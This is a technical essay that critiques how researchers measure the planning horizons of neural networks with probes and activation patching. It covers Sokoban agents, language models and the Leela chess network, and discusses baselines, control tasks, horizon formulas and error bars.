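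Bush and colleagues compared their Sokoban probes only with probes on the raw board. The closest they came to testing an untrained network was probing the agent at every million steps of its early training. Scores rose quickly and were still slightly below the final ones after 50 million steps, but the labels changed along with the agent. A proper baseline would run an untrained network on the boards that the finished agent visited and use it to predict the finished agent's moves. This might reduce the 1×1 probes' large lead over the raw-board probes, since an untrained DRC also spreads information about the board to every square. I expect most of the lead would remain, because even the 3×3 raw-board probe scores far lower, but the published scores are not enough to confirm this.

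A baseline also has to be measured at every distance. Suppose a researcher requires 80% accuracy, and the agent's probe scores 95% at five steps and 84% at 50. The horizon is then at least 50 steps. If the levels are full of corridors, the raw-board probe might score 85% at five steps and still 82% at 50, so the walls account for almost all of that horizon. If the baseline instead falls to 30% at 50 steps, the same 84% is strong evidence that the agent has computed something about the distant future. The average scores in the table don't show how quickly the baseline falls as k grows.

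Some baselines are the same at every distance. *Where's the Plan?* uses token frequencies, so its decodable horizon ends where the probe's accuracy falls to the baseline's fixed level. A baseline that also used the current token would probably be higher at short distances, because nearby words help predict each other.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. The language network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call this a *control task*, and define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

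The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. The probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have done nearly as well with arbitrary labels.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Part-of-speech probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is a good clue to its part of speech. A Sokoban probe might likewise score well on an early layer because that layer preserves the layout of the walls.

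A control task that gives each word a random label depends on the same words appearing in training and testing. Whole Sokoban levels don't recur if the researcher splits the data properly, but small patterns do. An equivalent control would give each 3×3 arrangement of walls, boxes and targets a random direction and keep it the same across levels. If a probe learned these directions easily, its success on the real label would be less impressive.

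*Refit the Probe* uses a different control, which swaps whole label sequences between examples. In Sokoban, each episode would get another episode's label maps. This preserves how often each answer occurs and how long it persists, but breaks the link with the agent's activations. On a bracket-matching task, control probes stayed within 0.001 of the 24.2% that position alone would give, while the real probes reached 100%. When the test set contains new levels, this control can't measure memorisation the way Hewitt and Liang's does, because there is nothing useful to memorise. It is better at exposing leaks between the training and test sets, and at showing how well a probe can do at each distance using only the answer frequencies.

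Control tasks have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method had the lowest selectivity of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. A network that represents word identity makes random word labels easy to learn, so selectivity partly measures the network too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes only that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features. Low selectivity in a probe used to estimate a planning horizon would be a reason to try a smaller probe before trusting the estimate.

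### How the method changes the answer in language models

Two studies of language models show how much results depend on these choices. *Internal Planning in Language Models* starts with a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, and measures how much information its activations on the first 8 to 24 tokens contain about what comes later.

The paper's probes for the model's later internal states had two layers each and gave inconclusive results. Their input combined the activations of all layers at all of the early positions, which is about 390,000 numbers for a prefix of average length in a model with 24 layers and 1,024 activations per layer. Probes that predicted the model's tokens were clearly better than chance only for the next token, and beyond it their accuracy hardly changed with distance.

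The paper attributes the problem to probing itself, giving the example of a target that is always 0. A probe predicts this target perfectly from any input, although the input contains no information about it. Errors at different distances are therefore hard to compare if the targets vary by different amounts. This is a good objection to raw errors, but researchers could address it by dividing each error by the variance of its own target. The paper instead divided all the errors by the largest one, which doesn't correct for differences in variance between targets.

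Its alternative to probes is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable A reduces uncertainty about another variable B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and the result is zero if A and B are independent. Estimating mutual information directly from hundreds of thousands of activations is infeasible, so the method first trains networks to compress them. One network maps all the early activations to one of 256 codes, and another maps the model's final-layer state at a later position to one of 64. The method then counts how often each pair of codes occurs together, computes the mutual information at each distance, and divides by the largest value.

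For the grammar, this measure fell to about a fifth of its initial value within 10 tokens. But for models trained to find a path between two points in a graph, given a list of its connections, it stayed high for later points on the path. On short paths with two intermediate points, the early activations contained more information about the second point than about the first, perhaps because the model works backwards from the goal.

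Mutual information doesn't require a trained probe, but it still needs a baseline. A transformer can look back at the list of connections whenever it produces a new token, so its later states depend on the list whether or not it planned the path beforehand. The early activations also depend on the list, and the two could share a lot of information for that reason alone. A comparison with codes made from the raw list would help separate this shared dependence from planning. The method also compresses the activations heavily, reducing an average of 591,360 numbers on short paths to one of 256 codes. The paper sensibly uses the measure only for comparisons within one experiment, so "a fifth by 10 tokens" can't be compared with a horizon measured by a probe.

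Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) redesigned the probe in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* to study models that write out their reasoning before answering, using 12 tasks with up to 4,000 training problems each. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes the activations of one layer at one token, adds a learned vector for the distance to the predicted token, and compresses the result with a nonlinear layer of 256 units. The model's own unchanged output layer then turns this into a prediction over the whole vocabulary. Because the added vector represents the distance, one probe can cover all distances up to eight tokens. Other versions predict the final answer or the total length of the reasoning.

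The researchers tested a general model, Qwen3-32B, and a smaller one that they had trained on the tasks. Probe accuracy generally fell for tokens further ahead, even with the smaller model, which did better on this test. They counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five, and by that generous standard accuracy exceeded 50% for the next two tokens. Accuracy held up further ahead only on tasks such as Parity, where the model counts how often a digit occurs and says whether the total is odd or even. The written reasoning on those tasks follows a regular pattern, so a probe could do well from the pattern alone.

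The final answer to a parity problem is a much better test, because guessing is right 50% of the time at every distance and the pattern of the text doesn't help. As the smaller model counted the last four digits, the probe's score was 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 and then 0.97, so the answer became decodable only when the count was finished. Questions about general knowledge gave an earlier signal, but on almost all tasks the early signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore regard the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan.

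They also found a baseline problem in their own results. Early activations predicted the length of the reasoning well on Parity, but this may not be evidence of a long plan, because the length is roughly proportional to the number of digits in the question, which is available to the model from the start. On a graph task where the length depends on the path rather than the input size, the prediction was unreliable.

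Their probe reads only one position, but a transformer can store information at earlier positions and retrieve it later. The narrow input may therefore account for some of the short horizon. It is unlikely to explain the result on Parity, because the models' answers were close to random when they had to answer without written reasoning. If the answer had been available at another position, the models should have been able to use it.

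## Turning accuracy at each distance into a horizon

After scoring a probe at every distance, researchers must reduce the scores to a single horizon. Let A(k) be the probe's accuracy on events exactly k steps ahead, and B(k) a baseline probe's accuracy on the same events. Researchers can summarise these two curves in at least three reasonable ways, and the resulting horizons can differ by a factor of five for the same agent.

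The *threshold horizon* is the largest distance at which the probe's accuracy still reaches a chosen level τ:

H_threshold = max { k : A(k) ≥ τ }

The *margin horizon* is the largest distance at which the probe still beats the baseline by a chosen amount δ:

H_margin = max { k : A(k) − B(k) ≥ δ }

The *skill area* adds up the probe's advantage over every distance from 1 to K, the longest distance measured:

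S = Σ [A(k) − B(k)] / [1 − B(k)]

Each term in this sum is the share of the baseline's errors that the probe avoids. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a probe that does no better than the baseline, so the total is in steps. A probe that is perfect for 20 steps and then no better than the baseline has a skill area of 20.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe levels in which the walls determine most of the late moves, so the baseline improves with distance at first.

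| Steps ahead (invented data) | 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, A(k) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Baseline, B(k) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| A(k) − B(k) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Share of baseline errors avoided | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With τ = 0.80, the threshold horizon is 50 steps. With δ = 0.20, the margin horizon is 10 steps. The skill area is 10 × (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.10) = 22.5 steps. The choice of cut-off affects the result about as much as the choice of formula. Raising τ to 0.90 shortens the threshold horizon to 20 steps, and lowering δ to 0.05 lengthens the margin horizon to 40.

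The threshold horizon suits someone who wants to forecast the agent's moves and doesn't care whether the information comes from the agent or the walls. If the baseline in the table were 0.50 at every distance, the threshold horizon would still be 50 steps, but the margin horizon would rise to at least 60 steps and the skill area to 42.

However, the margin can't exceed the baseline's error rate. Where the baseline is right 80% of the time, even a perfect probe leads by only 0.20, so with δ = 0.25 no probe could pass at any distance from 21 to 50 steps in the table. The skill area corrects for this by dividing the margin by the baseline's error rate, but it hides the shape of the curve. An area of 22.5 could come from near-perfect predictions for 22 steps or from avoiding half of the baseline's errors for 45. The area also becomes erratic when the baseline is almost always right, because the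 denominator is then close to zero. Researchers should publish both curves with whichever summary they choose.

Noise can also lengthen either of the first two horizons, since one score that is high by chance at a long distance is enough. A stricter rule would require every shorter distance to pass as well.

### What the 50-step result counts

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their box-direction probe predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. In the caption of the graph behind this claim, they write more specifically that the probe predicts at least 90% of the moves 50 steps before they occur. This most naturally describes recall, the share of actual pushes that the probe had already predicted. False predictions don't lower recall, so a probe could raise it by predicting a push on more squares.

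This is hard to avoid with a place-indexed label. If the probe marks a square with an arrow and no box ever leaves that square, the false arrow has no distance, because there is no push to count back from. Recall can therefore be split by distance, but splitting precision requires an extra convention for assigning distances to false arrows.

The probe's overall F1 of 86.4% does account for false arrows, and combining it with recall gives a rough estimate of their number. This F1 probably covers only the four directions. If it included NEVER, it would equal plain accuracy, and a probe that always output NEVER would score highly. If recall over all distances is 90% and both figures come from the same data, precision must be about 83%. For every 100 squares with a push to come, the probe would then draw about 108 arrows, 90 of them right and 18 wrong. At most 10 of the wrong arrows could be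 on squares where the box later went another way, so at least eight would be on squares that no box ever left. If recall is higher than 90%, precision must be lower than 83%.

That is a good result for a linear probe on hard levels, but readers of the arrow map should expect roughly one in six arrows to be wrong.

Using recall also complicates the comparison with a baseline. The single-square baseline that Bush and colleagues used never predicts three of the four directions, partly because it defaults to NEVER in uncertain cases, so its recall on those three is zero at every distance. For a fair B(k), the baseline's threshold should be lowered until it produces as many false arrows as the real probe. Taufeeque and colleagues give no baseline curve, so their result yields only the threshold horizon, which is at least 50 steps for τ = 0.90. Because the levels are hard, the walls alone are unlikely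 to account for this, but the paper doesn't show how much the walls contribute.

### Which episodes have events 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode, so a push can count at a distance of 50 only if it happens at about step 55 or later. The median solution for unfiltered training levels is 30 steps, so most of these levels would contribute nothing to the 50-step score.

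The hard levels supply more late pushes, but the agent often fails them. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reports that the same network solves 42.8% of hard levels without extra thinking time. The failed episodes end in aimless walking, so they contribute many states but probably few late pushes. The 50-step score therefore comes disproportionately from episodes where the agent's plan worked.

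A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that in each of 100 levels the agent plans a push 50 steps ahead, but makes that push only in the 43 levels it goes on to solve. The probe finds the planned push in 40 of those 43 levels and in all 57 of the others. Its recall at 50 steps is 40/43, or 93%, but only 40 of the 97 pushes it predicts happen, so its precision is 41%. Both numbers are useful, because the probe reads the agent's plans very well, yet an observer who used it to forecast the agent's behaviour would be wrong more often than right.

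The changing mix of episodes also affects the shape of the curve. A(5) covers nearly every episode, while A(50) covers only the long ones. If the probe is more accurate on levels with long solutions, perhaps because these contain long corridors, the curve can stay flat even though accuracy falls with distance within every level. Researchers can check for this by computing the whole curve using only episodes with pushes at all distances up to 50.

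Two further biases work in opposite directions:

- Leaving out the first five steps makes the horizon longer, because it removes the states in which the plan is least complete. On a level with a 30-step solution, those steps are a sixth of the episode. They are also when the agent may make a push that it can't undo, so a horizon measured from step five onwards doesn't show how far ahead the agent had planned when it made its first moves.
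- The time limit probably makes the horizon shorter. A state with a push 50 steps ahead must come from the first 70 steps of an episode, whereas a state with a push one step ahead can come from anywhere. Since the agent's plan improves with time, the long-distance scores rest on less finished plans.

Plotting accuracy against both the distance and the number of steps already taken would separate these effects from the effect of distance, if there are enough episodes to cover the combinations.

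### Single moves and whole plans

A probe can find 90% of the pushes 50 steps ahead and still get far fewer than 90% of 50-step plans entirely right. If a plan contained 50 moves and the probe had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would get the whole plan right with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

That figure is too pessimistic for Sokoban, partly because many of the 50 steps are walking. Under the same assumption, a plan with 10 pushes would be entirely right 35% of the time. The errors also aren't independent. If the probe predicts the wrong route for a box around an obstacle, it will probably be wrong on every square of that detour, so fewer plans contain a mistake than if the same number of errors were independent. If the probe gets each plan either entirely right or entirely wrong, whole-plan accuracy is 90% however many pushes there are. If there is exactly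 one error in every 10-push plan, whole-plan accuracy is 0%. Per-move accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with any whole-plan accuracy from 0% to 90%.

Multiplying accuracies can be very misleading, as another experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows. To run their network on boards of other sizes, they replaced its output layer with a much simpler readout, which matched the original next action only 77.9% of the time on medium levels. If every mismatch caused the attempt to fail, a 30-move solution would succeed about once in 1,800 attempts. But the modified network solved 221 of 486 levels that were no larger than the ones it had trained on. These levels came from other puzzle collections, and some were easy, but that can't explain such a large difference. Many mismatches must have been harmless, and the agent could often recover from the others because it saw the new board after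 every move.

A probe's forecast can't recover this way because it comes from a single moment. Researchers who want a horizon for whole plans should therefore measure it directly, for example by starting at each box, following the probe's arrows from square to square, and counting the correct pushes before the first mistake. Taufeeque and colleagues already measure the length of such chains, but they don't check them against the agent's later moves.

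Even a perfect chain for every box would be an incomplete plan. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the box-direction probe leaves out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the path it will take to reach them. Their separate probes have an F1 of 74.2% for which box the agent will move next and 54.3% for which target it will fill next. Both events are usually much less than 50 steps away. So a linear probe often fails to find which box the agent will move next, although the agent's activations can contain an accurate route for a box it won't touch for another 50 steps.

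### Short-term and long-term path channels

In their later work, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far ahead the network's individual activations predict box pushes, without training a probe. The network has 96 *channels*, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel has one activation per square. They inspected every channel by hand and found 20 that each stand for pushing a box in one direction. They call these and the similar channels for the agent's own movements *path channels*.

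The path channels cover different distances. Thirteen of the 20 box channels are short-term and predict pushes with an AUC above 0.95 for about the next 10 steps. The other seven are long-term and predict pushes better beyond that. Together, they predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 0.95. A researcher who read only short-term channels would report a horizon of about 10 steps for a network that represents pushes five times as far ahead.

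The long-term channels solve a problem that a single map of directions can't. Suppose that one box will soon move right from a square, and a second box will later move down from the same square. A map with one arrow per square has no room for the second push. The network stores both, in separate channels:

1. Before the first push, the short-term channel for "right" is active at the square, and so is the long-term channel for "down".
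2. The long-term channel also feeds the short-term channel for "down", but the active "right" channel suppresses it.
3. When the agent pushes the first box right, the network receives the new board, and this input erases the completed move from the "right" channel.
4. The suppression ends, and "down" becomes active in the short-term channel, ready for the second box.

Taufeeque and colleagues found this pattern by averaging activations over many squares where a push in one direction followed a push in another. The long-term signal usually fades after the handover, but the signal for "up" does not.

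The network therefore represents places and, coarsely, time, as "soon" or "later", so the usual place-indexed probe misses some of the plan. At a square that two boxes will cross, the probe is trained to predict the first push and ignore the signal for the second. Adding a label for the second push would let researchers measure a horizon for these later crossings.

An AUC above 0.95 at 50 steps is a different measure from the probe's 90% recall at 50 steps, and it doesn't account for how rare the event is. Suppose that one of 64 squares will have a downward push exactly 50 steps from now, and that the channel's values follow two bell curves of equal width, one for that square and one for the rest. With an AUC of about 0.96, a threshold that catches 90% of such pushes would also flag 10% of the other squares, which is about six false alarms for each push. Some of those squares would have a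 downward push at another distance, and flagging them is consistent with the plan, so the AUC probably understates how well the channel represents it. But an observer still couldn't use the channel to identify which square the push 50 steps away will come from.

The AUC curves have no baseline, but Taufeeque and colleagues made a related comparison. They fitted a linear regression to each channel's activations, using the current board and the agent's future moves as inputs. For the box channels, the fitted values had an average correlation of 66% with the real ones, compared with 21% when the regression used only the current board. The channels therefore contain a good deal of information about the future that a linear regression on the current board doesn't capture. The comparison wasn't split by distance, so it doesn't show whether the difference is as large at 50 steps as at five.

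A horizon can span many steps even when the route for each box is short. On a level enlarged to 40 × 40 squares, the network's representation of a box's route faded after 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed the level. On an ordinary board, four routes of that length plus the walking between them can easily take more than 50 steps.

### Predicting from distance alone

A predictor can also look good because it has learned how the answers change with time. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested for this in a language-model agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game. The agent writes a plan near the start. The researchers then replay the same episode with the plan removed from the agent's history, and measure how much its activations differ from the original ones. They call this difference the contrast. (It measures the influence of a past plan, so it is not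 a planning horizon.)

Averaged over layers, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. Mehta and Datta trained a linear probe on the activations of one layer to predict the contrast at later actions. On tasks not used in training, the probe accounted for about 85% of the variance (R² = 0.847).

They then built a baseline that received only the number of actions since the plan and that number squared. Its R² was 0.575. The probe had easy access to the same information, since another probe could read the step number from that layer with an R² of 0.978. Much of the probe's apparent success could therefore have come from tracking the step number.

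The formula used for the skill area gives (0.847 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.64, so the probe removes 64% of the error that the step-only baseline leaves. Mehta and Datta's slightly different calculation, which first subtracts the baseline's predictions, gives 57%. By either measure, the activations contain information beyond the step number, but less than the original score suggests.

A Sokoban probe could use a similar shortcut. Early in an episode, many squares still have a push to come, and near the end almost none do. A probe that can decode how long the episode has been running can adjust how often it predicts NEVER, which will improve its overall F1 even if it decodes nothing about the route. Scoring each distance separately removes part of the problem, because every event in A(50) is equally far away. But those events come from different points in the episode, so the baseline for B(k)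 should receive the step number along with the board.

### Error bars for a horizon

The states in one episode share the same walls, boxes and plan, so a probe that gets one route wrong can make dozens of errors at once. Treating every state or square as a separate observation therefore makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. The simplest remedy is to resample whole episodes, a form of the bootstrap. From a test set of 1,000 episodes, for example, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the states in each episode drawn. The researcher then computes A(k) and B(k) from this sample and applies the chosen horizon formula. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give an interval for the horizon. The probe and the baseline must use the same resampled episodes each time, because otherwise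 differences between easy and hard levels add noise to the margin. If several episodes come from one level, the researcher should resample levels instead.

The interval can be wide when the curve is flat near the threshold, because the uncertainty in steps is roughly the uncertainty in accuracy divided by the slope of the curve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 episodes supply 1,200 pushes at a distance of 50, that the probe gets 90% of them right, and that accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points per step. If all 1,200 pushes were independent, accuracy would be uncertain by about ±1.7 points and the horizon by about ±8 steps. If the probe tends to get all the pushes in an episode right or all of them wrong, there are effectively only 300 independent observations, and the uncertainty is ±3.4 points, or ±17 steps.

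Taufeeque and colleagues report an F1 of 86.4% ± 0.1 points, based on 1,000 resamples, but they don't state what they resampled. They probably didn't resample levels. Even if the test data covered all 3,332 hard levels, an interval that narrow would require the probe's score to vary by only about three points from level to level, which is hard to believe when the agent solves some levels and gets stuck in others. They also chose the probe's settings and measured its F1 on a held-out 20% of time steps, rather than on held-out levels. This can leak information between neighbouring states, although a linear probe with fewer than a thousand weights can't memorise much. They give no interval for the 50-step figure, which is based on far fewer episodes than the F1.

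Resampling by episode also requires keeping the results of each episode. In a separate experiment, Mehta and Datta ran an agent five times on each of 30 tasks under several conditions, but kept only the totals for each condition. They gave no error bars because runs of the same task are not independent and they could no longer group the runs by task.

When many of the resampled curves are still above the threshold at the longest distance measured, the upper end of the interval is unknown, and researchers can report only "at least K steps". The interval also applies only to the network tested. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of each type from different random starting points and selected one for their main analysis. Resampling that network's episodes can't measure how much the horizons of the other four would differ.

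## A worked measurement in chess: three, five and seven plies ahead

Two studies have probed Leela's network for future moves and tested whether its choice of move depends on the information they found. Jenner and colleagues measured the third ply. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their method to the fifth and seventh plies and concluded that the network can process information up to "seven moves ahead". The evidence is strong at the third ply, varies with the type of position at the fifth, and is weak at the seventh.

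### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its *principal variation*, the best sequence of moves for both sides. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

They kept a puzzle only if it met these conditions:

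- Leela gives at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- A much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of those moves at most 10%.
- The weaker network gives at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

The first condition solves a problem with the labels, which come from the puzzle's solution instead of Leela's play. When Leela fails a puzzle, it may be following one of many wrong lines, and researchers don't know which to look for.

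The second condition removes puzzles that simple pattern matching can solve. In a post about the work, Jenner recalls that early results were noisy and effects often small until the team added this filter. The third condition makes the player's next move predictable in principle, since that move usually depends on the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. (Cruz reports stricter thresholds for the same puzzles, 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply, so the exact filter is slightly uncertain.)

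### Probing the third ply

The probe predicts the third ply in two stages. It starts from the square where the first ply lands, t₁, which researchers can get from Leela's output. It then gives every square y on the board a score for how likely the third ply is to land there:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

Here h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y, U and V are learned matrices that each compress such a list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned bias. A softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The second stage uses the same formula, with its own matrices, to find the square the piece will move from, given the predicted landing square. In the knight puzzle, the probe should pick h4 by comparing every square with g6, then pick d4 by comparing every square with h4.

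Each stage has about 49,000 weights, 300 times as many as the single-square Sokoban probes. Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% (± 1 point) after layer 12 (layers are numbered 0 to 14). Probes on an untrained copy of the network reached 15% (± 2 points), so the best probe on the trained network made about 91% fewer errors.

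The paper describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the third move, but the caption of the graph it comes from mentions only the landing square. If the caption is right, accuracy for the whole move could be lower.

The baseline is also limited because an untrained network contains no knowledge of chess. The comparison shows only that training made the third ply easier to read. A probe on the weaker network would be a harder test, because that network can't find the winning moves but might still represent obvious threats that reveal the third ply's square.

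### Patching the third ply's square

To find out whether Leela's choice of move depends on this information, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input:

1. They made a small change to the puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, so that the winning move was no longer good. Out of a few hundred possible changes, they chose one that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.
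2. They ran Leela on the changed position and saved its activations.
3. They ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much this reduced the log odds of the winning move, ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is its probability.

If the log odds fall sharply, the square contained information that Leela needed to find the move.

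Replacing the activations at the third ply's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged 0.55, excluding the first ply's landing square and the square the researchers had changed. So when Leela chooses its first move, it relies unusually heavily on the landing square of its second move.

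The information also has to get from that square to the first ply's square, where the network computes the probability of the first move. Transformers pass information between positions through *attention heads*. Each of Leela's 360 heads has a table of 64 × 64 weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other square. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often has a large weight for passing information from the third ply's square to the first ply's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The probe's formula is modeled on the way this head computes its weights.

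Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after it has moved. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with more than three plies, they took the heads for the piece that moves on the third ply and blocked information flowing out of the square it moves to. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network computes some consequences of the third ply, so its horizon may extend beyond that ply.

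### Sorting longer lines by their squares

Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares on which the pieces land. The first ply's square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two plies land on g6 and the third on h4. These patterns matter most for the results:

| Pattern | Sequence of plies |
| --- | --- |
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves somewhere else |
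| 123 | All three plies land on different squares |
| 11223 | The opponent captures on the second and fourth plies, then the player moves to a third square |
| 11233 | The opponent captures on the second ply, and the player captures on the fifth the piece that moved on the fourth |

The notation separates cases that a single average would combine, and it shows when a test can't distinguish two plies. In pattern 112, for example, patching square 1 affects information about both the player's first move and the opponent's reply.

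For three-ply and five-ply lines, Cruz reused the 22,000 or so puzzles from the earlier study. Few of those have long solutions, so Cruz selected another 2,200 puzzles with exactly seven plies from the full Lichess database of about four million. To find that many, Cruz loosened the filters. The weaker network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and it no longer had to give a high probability to the opponent's reply. Leela still had to give at least 50% to each of the first three plies, but not to the fifth or seventh.

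### Probing the fifth and seventh plies

Cruz trained probes to predict the landing square of each ply. In pattern 12345, where all five squares are different, the probes predicted both players' squares with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. Accuracy was lower for later plies, except that the opponent's fourth ply was harder to predict than the player's fifth.

One plausible reason is that the player in these puzzles has exactly one winning move at each of their turns, but the opponent's best reply need not be unique. On the fourth ply, a losing opponent may have several equally bad replies that all allow the same fifth ply.

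This exception can change the measured horizon. If every shorter distance must also meet the accuracy standard, a low score on the fourth ply could limit the horizon to three plies. If only the player's own moves count, the horizon could be five. Researchers therefore need to say whether they count the opponent's plies.

The probes on an untrained network were noticeably more accurate for the first two plies than for later ones. The trained network's lead on those two plies is therefore smaller than its accuracy alone suggests. Cruz thinks common patterns in chess openings might explain the untrained network's higher accuracy on early plies, but this fits poorly with the puzzles, which mostly come from tactical positions later in the game. Immediate moves may be easier to guess from the current placement of the pieces.

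For the seventh ply, Cruz used pattern 1123456. Accuracy again fell for moves further ahead and rose through the layers, except for a sharp drop at the last layer, probably because the network only has to output the next move. Cruz describes the seventh-ply probe as only slightly better than one on an untrained network.

A difference that small could be noise. Suppose 300 of the 2,200 puzzles have this pattern, 30% of them are in the test set, and the probe is right 20% of the time. Its accuracy would then be uncertain by about ±8 points, before counting the uncertainty of the baseline.

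The seventh-ply score could also be too low, because the loosened filters make the labels less reliable at long distances. If Leela's line has a different fifth ply from the solution's, a probe that reads Leela's line perfectly could be marked wrong from there on. Unforced replies cause the same problem. Suppose Leela's line matches the solution's reply 80% of the time at each of the second, fourth and sixth plies, and any other reply leads to a different seventh ply. Even a perfect reading of Leela's line would then match the solution's seventh ply only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time.

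The comparison with the 92% at the third ply is also unfair because Jenner and colleagues had over 15,000 training puzzles, while a probe for one seven-ply pattern can have at most a fraction of 2,200. The decline within pattern 1123456 is more informative because the probes for all its plies use the same puzzles.

### Patching ply by ply

Cruz also patched the landing squares of later plies. Setting these results beside the probes' gives a more complete picture of the horizon:

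| Ply | Whose move | Probe | Effect of patching its square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Opponent | High accuracy, but the untrained baseline is also relatively high | Little direct effect |
| 3 | Player | 92%, against 15% on an untrained network | Large on average, larger in 112 than in 123 |
| 4 | Opponent | Harder to predict than the fifth ply | Little direct effect |
| 5 | Player | Less accurate than at the third ply | Strong in 11223, moderate in 11234, very weak in 11233 |
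| 7 | Player | Slightly better than on an untrained network | Small, and varies by pattern |

The results for the opponent's plies don't necessarily mean that Leela ignores the opponent. Jenner and colleagues point out that losing information about the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the player's first move look worse. The patching test only measures support for the first move, so it could easily miss information about a reply that counts against that move. They also note that the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious.

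The effect for each of the player's plies depends on the two plies before it. Cruz found the largest effects when the opponent had just captured the player's last piece to move (as in 112 and 11223), smaller ones when the three squares were all different, and the smallest when the player captured the piece that the opponent had just moved (as in 11233). This order holds for the third and fifth plies, and partly for the seventh.

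It is unclear why the fifth ply matters so little in 11233. Capturing a piece that has just arrived may be such a standard response that the network doesn't need to store it separately. Or the information may be stored somewhere other than the landing square, in which case patching one square at a time would miss it.

L12H12 follows a similar order at different distances. In 11223 and 11234, it passes information from the fifth ply's square to the first ply's, and in a few seven-ply patterns it has a small effect on information from the seventh. Cruz concludes that the head responds to the arrangement of the squares, whichever ply they belong to. There are exceptions, such as 12334, where the head mainly uses the third ply's square although the pattern of the last three plies predicts it would use the fifth's.

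### What "seven moves ahead" means

Both studies use "move" to mean a ply, whereas chess players often count a move by each side as one move. If the move about to be played is the first ply, the seventh is the player's own fourth move, six plies later. If we treat the opponent as part of the environment, the seventh ply is only three of the agent's decisions after the first, so chess distances aren't comparable with the 50 environment steps in Sokoban.

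A seventh-ply probe passes if the threshold is a very small margin over the untrained baseline. If it had to beat the baseline by 20 points, for instance, it would fail, and the horizon would probably be five plies in the patterns where the fifth is easy to decode. Cruz calls the seventh ply close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, based on weak results from both the probe and patching. These results are better evidence of traces of information up to the seventh ply in some forced lines than of a general ability to plan seven plies ahead.

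### How the choice of positions shapes the result

The puzzles also limit how long a horizon researchers can find. Most solutions in the original set contain only two moves by the player, so they end at the third ply. If that ply is checkmate, there is no fifth ply to represent, and even a perfect player's horizon is three plies. Seventh-ply scores come only from the unusual positions where one side has a winning line of at least seven plies.

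The filters also raise the share of sacrifices. The first two plies land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Jenner and colleagues found most effects much weaker when these squares differed. In those puzzles, zeroing L12H12's weight between the squares of the third and first plies even had less effect than zeroing its other weights. The average effects across the original puzzles would therefore probably be smaller.

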